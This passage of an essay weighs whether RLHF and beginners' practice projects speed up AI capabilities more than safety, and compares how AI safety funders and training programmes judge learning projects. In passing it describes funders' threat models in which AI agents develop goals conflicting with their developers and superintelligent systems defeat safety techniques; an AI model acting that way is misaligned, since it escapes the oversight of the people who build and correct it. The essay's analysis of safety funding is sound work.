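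Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a convenient way to use a model that was already much better than the public realised. He had seen only modest differences between versions of GPT-3.5 trained with and without RLHF. The commenter then cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for hostile replies. Someone outside Microsoft had guessed that the company trained it without RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion could separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of a better model and a free website.

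Christiano and the commenter narrowed their disagreement. Christiano was willing to accept an extra $10 billion of investment, or 2 to 5 per cent of a total AI investment of $200–500 billion. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build human-level AI, and because a race might have much larger effects. If RLHF was responsible for half of this effect, the commenter's estimate implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks, before allowing for other people developing it later.

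Another participant in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* argued that Christiano's work made no difference if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if nobody else would have. Christiano rejected both points, replying that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful effect has to be "quantitatively compared against positive effects".

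A simple model makes his point clearer. Suppose that a piece of research brings dangerous AI forward by *w* weeks, but brings the safety research that builds on it forward by *s* weeks. When dangerous AI arrives, safety researchers will be ahead of where they would otherwise have been by:

s − w weeks

If *w* is 4, they gain 22 weeks when *s* is 26 and lose two when *s* is 2. The participants argued at length about *w* but never estimated *s*, so they couldn't settle whether the work was worth doing.

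Christiano's concession about *s* therefore damages his case more than the argument over ChatGPT does. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3. He had expected techniques like debate to become interesting with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. The people who wanted to build on RLHF could have waited for bigger models and worked on something else, which he called the most compelling argument against the work's impact. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let others advance capabilities looks better in hindsight for this case, though Christiano could still say that researchers learned from the attempt and gained experience turning theory into working systems.

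He also didn't think RLHF research should automatically count as safety research. He wanted each project to have its own argument that it would help with an important failure.

### When both effects are close to zero

Most newcomers will never work on anything as influential as RLHF. In a LessWrong discussion about whether people worried about AI should avoid capabilities work, one commenter advised them to try to set a record on an Atari benchmark because they would learn so much. Nearly all of the commenter's many ideas for improving AI systems had failed or turned out to be old. The commenter estimated that if a bright doctoral student gave up capabilities research, the effect on when human-level AI arrives would be "about zero".

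A commenter in the same discussion objected that most individuals have a tiny expected effect on a hard problem, including the problem of making AI safe, so anyone who rounds the harm down to zero should do the same with the benefit. That would leave no reason to do the project except that it might be fun. The project should instead be judged on whether its expected benefit is larger than its expected harm.

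Small effects can also add up. The commenter who recommended Atari guessed that if a fifth of all capabilities researchers left, progress would slow by 5 to 10 per cent. Any one of those departures would make no visible difference on its own.

To compare the two effects, we can return to the engineer whose 80-hour project added an expected 60 hours of safety work to her career. Imagine that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 2,500 on safety, each for 2,000 hours a year. We can start with an unrealistically high estimate of the harm by treating her practice as if it were 80 hours of average capabilities research:

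80 ÷ 20,000,000 hours × 1 year ≈ 2 minutes of capabilities progress

60 ÷ 5,000,000 hours × 1 year ≈ 6 minutes of safety progress

Both effects are tiny, but the benefit is three times the harm. If an equally good applicant would almost certainly have taken her job, so that she adds only 12 hours of safety work, the benefit falls to just over a minute and the harm looks larger. Whether her practice does more harm than good then depends on whether it contributes anything to capabilities.

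Skill-building projects usually contribute almost nothing to AI capabilities. A participant in the LessWrong discussion had spent six months studying reinforcement learning and language models, and argued that this wasn't capabilities work because it didn't make anything possible that hadn't been possible before. Another participant distinguished skill-building from work on the critical path, meaning work that the next advance in general capabilities depends on. By this standard, even most doctoral research in machine learning does little for capabilities, because it concerns narrow methods that larger general models soon replace. Newgas's Game of Life code was also far from the critical path.

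Despite this distinction, some practice can still do harm. A learner who speeds up a library that every large company uses may be working on the critical path, as the figures for popular GPU software suggest, even if she did it only to learn. She can often get the same experience by reproducing a published result or testing whether it holds under different conditions. If she finds something that would help companies build more powerful models, she can keep it to herself, as several people in the discussion recommended. This puts her at a disadvantage with employers, who want to see published work, but beginners will rarely face the choice.

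How much time a learner spends worrying about externalities should therefore depend on who might use her work. If nobody would use it, the project has no direct effect on capabilities or safety, and only her later career matters. If AI companies would use it, she should estimate both effects before she starts, even if the project is small and she means well.

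## How funders and training programmes judge indirect benefits

Funders and training programmes regularly decide whether to support a project that will mainly teach its author something. Several publish their application questions, so readers can compare how much direct benefit each expects and whether learning counts in an applicant's favour.

### What applicants have to explain

BlueDot Impact requires little justification for small grants. People on its project course can apply for money to rent GPUs or use commercial models. BlueDot wants them to have some first experiments in mind, a rough idea of the cost, and the ability to "briefly articulate" how the project relates to AI safety. It expects to pay $50 to $100 at first and up to $500 once there are promising results, and it doesn't pay for people's time. The course takes 25 hours, and BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*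 tells participants that their write-up "becomes a public signal of your skills". BlueDot therefore treats evidence of ability as a good reason to fund a project if the applicant can connect the project to safety somehow.

BlueDot used a different standard for prizes. Jones (2024), in *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories*, offered £200 for the best technical project on its alignment course. The winner had to advance people's understanding, introduce a new approach or offer significant insight into an existing problem, and explain how this advanced technical safety. There were also £100 prizes for community building and for interactive presentation, but none for learning the most. The difference makes sense, because grants are awarded for what someone is expected to do later, while prizes show other students which finished projects to imitate.

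BlueDot asks more of applicants who want larger grants. In November 2026, its *Rapid Grants* offered up to $20,000, which could include living costs, and the application took 15 minutes. Applicants needed a worthwhile direction, evidence that they could make progress, and a clear use for the money. *Career Transition Grants* covered sums from $20,000 to $200,000 and required a written theory of change, milestones and samples of recent work. BlueDot also interviewed selected applicants. It accepted a missing skill as a reason for funding, but it wanted to understand how the applicant's plans would lower the risk of catastrophe.

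The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) leaves more to its managers' judgement. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, they are "most excited" about applicants with a clear theory of change, but they will also support a good project whose case is vaguer or less direct. *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* mentions grants that give researchers time to learn the background they need. One manager scores each application from −5 to +5, others can add their own scores, and the fund approves it if the average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. Managers screen for work that could speed up AI or make dangerous AI look safe, and negative scores let them count expected harm against a project. If two managers give a project +5 and +4 but a third expects it to do harm and gives it −2, the average is 2.3, which is below the threshold.

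Members of the same team had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many people in the field their first grant. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. One of its guest managers wrote on a forum that the fund was often keen to pay people to try alignment research for about six months, at 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry. But it didn't fund everyone who asked for six months' support. *The grant decision boundary*, a list of fictionalised applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a request for a six-month stipend to continue independent research on detecting deception.

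The LTFF announced in 2026 that it was closing. *Closing the LTFF* notes that other funders now make many career transition grants, which few did when the LTFF began. Its successor is looking for new projects and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes this funding as "tolerant of failure".

AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which people propose projects and recruit a team, usually of three to five. On the proposal form, applicants explain how the project would reduce risk if it succeeded, and what would have to be true of AI or of society for that to happen. They also give a first step, a backup plan and a concrete output, such as a paper or a web tool, and describe how the project could make the world worse, for instance by advancing AI capabilities. They have to list the skills their team members need, but the form has no question about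 what anyone would learn.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has separate programmes for research and training. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* set aside roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It described two threat models. In one, AI agents close to human ability develop goals that conflict with those of their developers. In the other, superintelligent systems defeat the safety techniques that worked on weaker ones. Coefficient Giving told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to these scenarios, and it directed people seeking career support elsewhere.

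Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* asks how a period of study or exploration would help someone enter a career that could reduce catastrophic risk, and whether the grant would make a difference. The plan may be unlikely to work, as long as the applicant has thought about it critically. One of its examples is a software engineer who studies for three months to gain certificates in information security. For courses and events, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* separates "capacity-building" from "object-level" work such as technical research, but says "the line can be fuzzy".

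| Programme | Threat model or theory of impact | Direct results | Learning | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot small grants | Brief link to AI safety | First experiments, then promising results | A main purpose, through the applicant's portfolio | Not asked |
| Research prize described by Jones | How the project advances technical safety | New understanding, approach or insight | Doesn't count | Not asked |
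| BlueDot career grants | Written theory of change | Outputs and milestones | Counts, including a specific missing skill | Not asked |
| ARM Fund | Clear one preferred, vaguer one accepted | Track record and a large possible success | Will pay for time to study | Screens for faster AI progress and safetywashing |
| AI Safety Camp | Theory of change and its assumptions | A named output | Skills needed, not skills gained | Section on how the project could do harm |
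| Coefficient Giving research grants | May ask for a link to two threat models | Research, preferably on a listed topic | Has a separate programme | Not a general criterion |
| Coefficient Giving career funding | How the career could reduce risk | Not required | The main purpose | Not asked |

Newgas's side projects would have fared differently under Coefficient Giving's rules for research grants. The Game of Life would have been ineligible, because projects had to study language models or offer insights that might transfer to them. Uppishcase fits one of the funder's favourite topics, which includes using a model's internal activity to steer it. The quiz fits "LLM psychology", a listed topic but not a favourite, under which the funder wanted to know whether models have stable values and preferences across different inputs. A proposal for the quiz would therefore have been considered, but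 Newgas would have had trouble connecting Hogwarts houses to either threat model.

### The cost of a loose label

Calling every practice project safety research makes the field look larger than it is. BlueDot says that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and, separately, that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. Someone who counted all the former students as safety researchers would arrive at a number more than three times the BlueDot chief executive's estimate of the full-time workforce. A policymaker might then conclude that the field has plenty of staff.

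Donors can make a similar mistake about what they are buying. If a programme spends $100,000 and reports 100 safety research projects, each appears to cost $1,000. But if 70 of them were practice, the donor has paid for 30 pieces of research at about $3,300 each, plus some training. This could still be a good use of the money, but the donor can't judge that without knowing about the training.

The label also lets weak work benefit from the reputation of better work, and weak work can damage that reputation. Transformer reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. It also quotes David Krueger, a professor of AI, who wrote on LessWrong that unsupported claims on the site lead some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident.

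Newgas had no reason to be embarrassed about rediscovering the two-bits-per-parameter result, because a learner who gets the standard answer has probably done the experiment correctly. A rediscovery is a problem only if readers mistake it for a new finding. However, most of the work that drew the complaints was presumably meant as research, so the complaints are better evidence that weak research damages the field's reputation than that practice projects do.

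### The cost of a strict label

A funder that requires a direct contribution will turn away beginners, who can seldom make one. If it also requires a record of safety work, beginners can't get funding until they have done the work the funding was supposed to make possible. ARM Fund avoids this by accepting other signs of ability from people with no safety experience. BlueDot similarly accepts strong work from another field when it assesses people for career grants.

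Applicants without personal connections can face a higher barrier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. BlueDot says it is more likely to give rapid grants to people from its courses or the wider safety community. This is reasonable for a funder that decides in about five days, but two equally good applicants may have different chances.

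A strict label could also discourage people from publishing small or negative results. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write, but Newgas's case suggests it can happen. He left his control project out of his post, partly because of Redwood's high bar for publication, but felt free to include the Harry Potter quiz. High standards may make the eventual write-up of the control project more accurate, but in the meantime readers saw only his less important work.

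Finally, the people who decide what qualifies tend to recognise what they already know. Coefficient Giving admitted that its 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe said people join in because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza.

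These are opinions, and a funder's list of topics can also steer researchers away from a fashionable method. In its list, Coefficient Giving asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach to finding features inside models. Given that preference, one of Newgas's June experiments might have been harder to fund than the quiz, even though it would have looked more like familiar safety research. The list would do more damage if people used it to define the field, because work outside it would then lose its chance of a grant and also stop being called AI safety research. Coefficient Giving said it expected to fund some research that fitted none of its categories.

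### The argument over AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has had to defend itself against both kinds of criticism. After funders declined to support it in its existing form, people argued on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong about whether it was worth its cost. One participant from 2021–22 thought the camp was less useful than MATS but about 50 times cheaper. If that is right, the camp needs only a fiftieth of MATS's benefit to do as much good per dollar.

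Sceptics doubted the quality of the research. Little-known project leads supervise inexperienced teams, and one critic questioned whether an organiser could tell good research from bad. Another commenter thought the chance that funders had a good reason for refusing was more than 30 per cent. The organisers replied that they were serving people whom MATS rejects or who can't leave their jobs for a full-time programme, and that some of these people later get into MATS.

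The two sides were partly judging different things. Someone judging the camp by its research output could point to a list of only eight papers since 2018, while the organisers had an overview of about 50 outputs, including forum posts. One organiser argued that neither total was a good measure, because most of the camp's value came from the skills people gained. A researcher at Apollo Research said they might well never have entered the field without the camp, and that about four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended one.

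This is weak evidence about the typical participant, since people who left the field are unlikely to be working at Apollo or reading the discussion. One organiser acknowledged that it is hard to know whether successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp. The camp had also paid an outside group to evaluate it. The lead evaluator had no connection with the camp, but a colleague had attended early editions, and much of the evaluation relied on alumni's opinions. A funder could reasonably want a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

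The claim about cost also leaves out participants' unpaid time. If five people each spend ten hours a week on a project for 12 weeks, they contribute 600 hours that no donor pays for. One recent participant told the organisers that he or she regretted joining because spending the time elsewhere would have taught more. The organisers replied that participants are adults who can read a project plan and decide for themselves. But participants can only judge well if the plans are informative, and the form that project leads fill in doesn't tell potential recruits what they could expect to learn.

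A lead whose honest answer on the form would be "my team will learn a lot" also has good reason to write something else. One organiser said that she filtered hard only for a theory of change, which she discussed with every lead. Its assumptions just had to be reasonable and consistent with each other. Her co-organiser believed that nobody could make human-level AI safe and accepted only projects that aimed to stop AI progress, while she accepted many that aimed to make AI safe. A project therefore needed a direct route to lower risk, even though most of its expected benefit was indirect, and that route could depend on assumptions that half the organisers rejected. The requirement does have an advantage, because people get more realistic practice from a project that could matter than from an exercise.

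### Judging training and research separately

One remedy is to judge training and research by separate criteria, as Coefficient Giving does. To see what this would change, suppose a programmer wants to practise writing GPU kernels by speeding up the Game of Life. She might ask for $300 of computing time, ask for $15,000 to live on during three months of study, or submit a paper about her kernel to a safety workshop.

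All three fail as research because they have no link to safety. The $300 is easy to approve as training if she is likely to use the skill in a safety job. The salary is harder to approve because three months is a long time to spend on a skill that AI is making less scarce, so she would need a broader plan and some evidence of where it leads. The paper has to be judged as research, since what she learned from the project doesn't help its readers.

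Rules for training allow a funder to support work that clearly isn't safety research. Robi Rahman, one of four past recipients described by Coefficient Giving, used part of a four-month grant to build a program that identifies endangered wildlife. He later tracked AI development at the research group Epoch AI, and now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. We can't learn from his case how often such grants work, because a funder presenting four former grantees will naturally choose successful ones. But the case does show that a funder can support this kind of project without calling it safety research.

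Projects that are valuable as both training and research are the main difficulty. Suppose a training programme and a research programme each fund any project worth at least 10 points by their own criteria. Replicating a safety experiment might be worth 7 points as training and 6 as research. Both programmes would reject it, although its total of 13 is higher than that of a pure training project that scores 10 and would be funded. Coefficient Giving expects many of its training grants to also have some direct value. A programme could solve the problem by checking that a project belongs mainly to its own category and then counting all of the project's benefits.

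### Stating the main expected benefit

Authors could also say in a sentence what they mainly expect a project to achieve. This would have taken Newgas almost no effort, because he had already written in his post that the Game of Life was practice. One team at AI Safety Camp in 2025 did this for a mixed project, reporting that its aim was to learn about automating research and to try automating some safety research.

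For the $300 grant, the funder can use the statement to decide which result to ask about afterwards. If the programmer promises to learn, she could show at the end that she can write a different kernel without help. If she promises a useful tool, she should be able to name someone who uses it. The statement is less helpful for the $15,000 salary, because that much money gives her a strong motive to describe her plan in whatever way is most likely to get funded. Applicants will be honest about learning only if they believe a funder will pay for it.

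This remedy differs most from separate criteria in how it treats the paper. A workshop with a research standard would reject it, but she could publish it on a forum with a note that it was mainly an exercise, and readers who want to learn CUDA could still benefit. Her peers could see a small result without mistaking it for a contribution to safety. However, people who count publications or skim titles may never see the note, so the information belongs in the title or a tag.

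### Asking for more proof as the cost rises

Careful review isn't always worth its cost. Suppose that 40% of applications to a fund are worthless and that an extra hour of review, at a cost of $100, would catch half of those. The expected saving on each application is:

0.4 × 0.5 × $300 = $60 for the computing grant

0.4 × 0.5 × $15,000 = $3,000 for the salary

The extra hour of review isn't worth its cost for the first grant, but it is well worth it for the second. The break-even point is a grant of $500, which is also BlueDot's limit for small computing grants. If the extra hour leads the reviewer to reject 5% of the good applications by mistake, and a good grant is worth three times what it costs, the break-even point rises to about $700.

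BlueDot's rules roughly follow this logic, but the thresholds have odd effects. The $15,000 salary falls under rapid grants, so the programmer would fill in a 15-minute form. If she wanted $25,000 for five months, she would need a theory of change, milestones and samples of her work. An applicant might therefore ask for slightly less than $20,000 to avoid the extra paperwork. Paying in stages is a good way to prevent this. BlueDot already does so with computing grants, asking for early results before it pays the larger sum. A funder could pay for one month of study before deciding on the other two.

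The size of a grant is a poor guide to some of its side effects. A mentor who gives the programmer an hour a week has less time for everyone else, and $300 of computing could be enough to test a method that makes models cheaper to train. Funders should therefore consider side effects whatever the size of the grant, though one question about them would be enough for most beginners' projects.

This remedy does not clearly settle how to judge the paper, since she requests no money for it. If 500 people each spend 20 minutes reading it, though, they spend about 167 hours in total, roughly twice the time its author spent on an 80-hour project. That is a reason to hold a prominent paper to a higher standard than an obscure one, but nobody knows beforehand how many people will read a paper.

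| Request | Separate criteria | Main benefit stated | Proof scaled to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 of computing | Approve as training | Approve, and check what she learned | Approve on a brief explanation |
| Three-month salary | Approve if the wider plan leads to safety work | Ask for more, since her statement isn't evidence | Ask for recent work and milestones, or pay for one month first |
| Published paper | Reject as safety research | Publish it as practice | Unclear, because the cost depends on its readership |

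All three approaches lead to the same decision on the $300, so a small funder can use whichever is easiest. For the salary, the first and third work well together, because one determines what the programmer has to prove and the other determines how thoroughly. Only the paper requires choosing between the approaches, and the choice depends on the venue. A workshop with 20 places has to reject most submissions, so it should use its research criteria, while a forum has room for everything and can ask for an honest label instead. Newgas could have met that requirement by changing only the title of his post.
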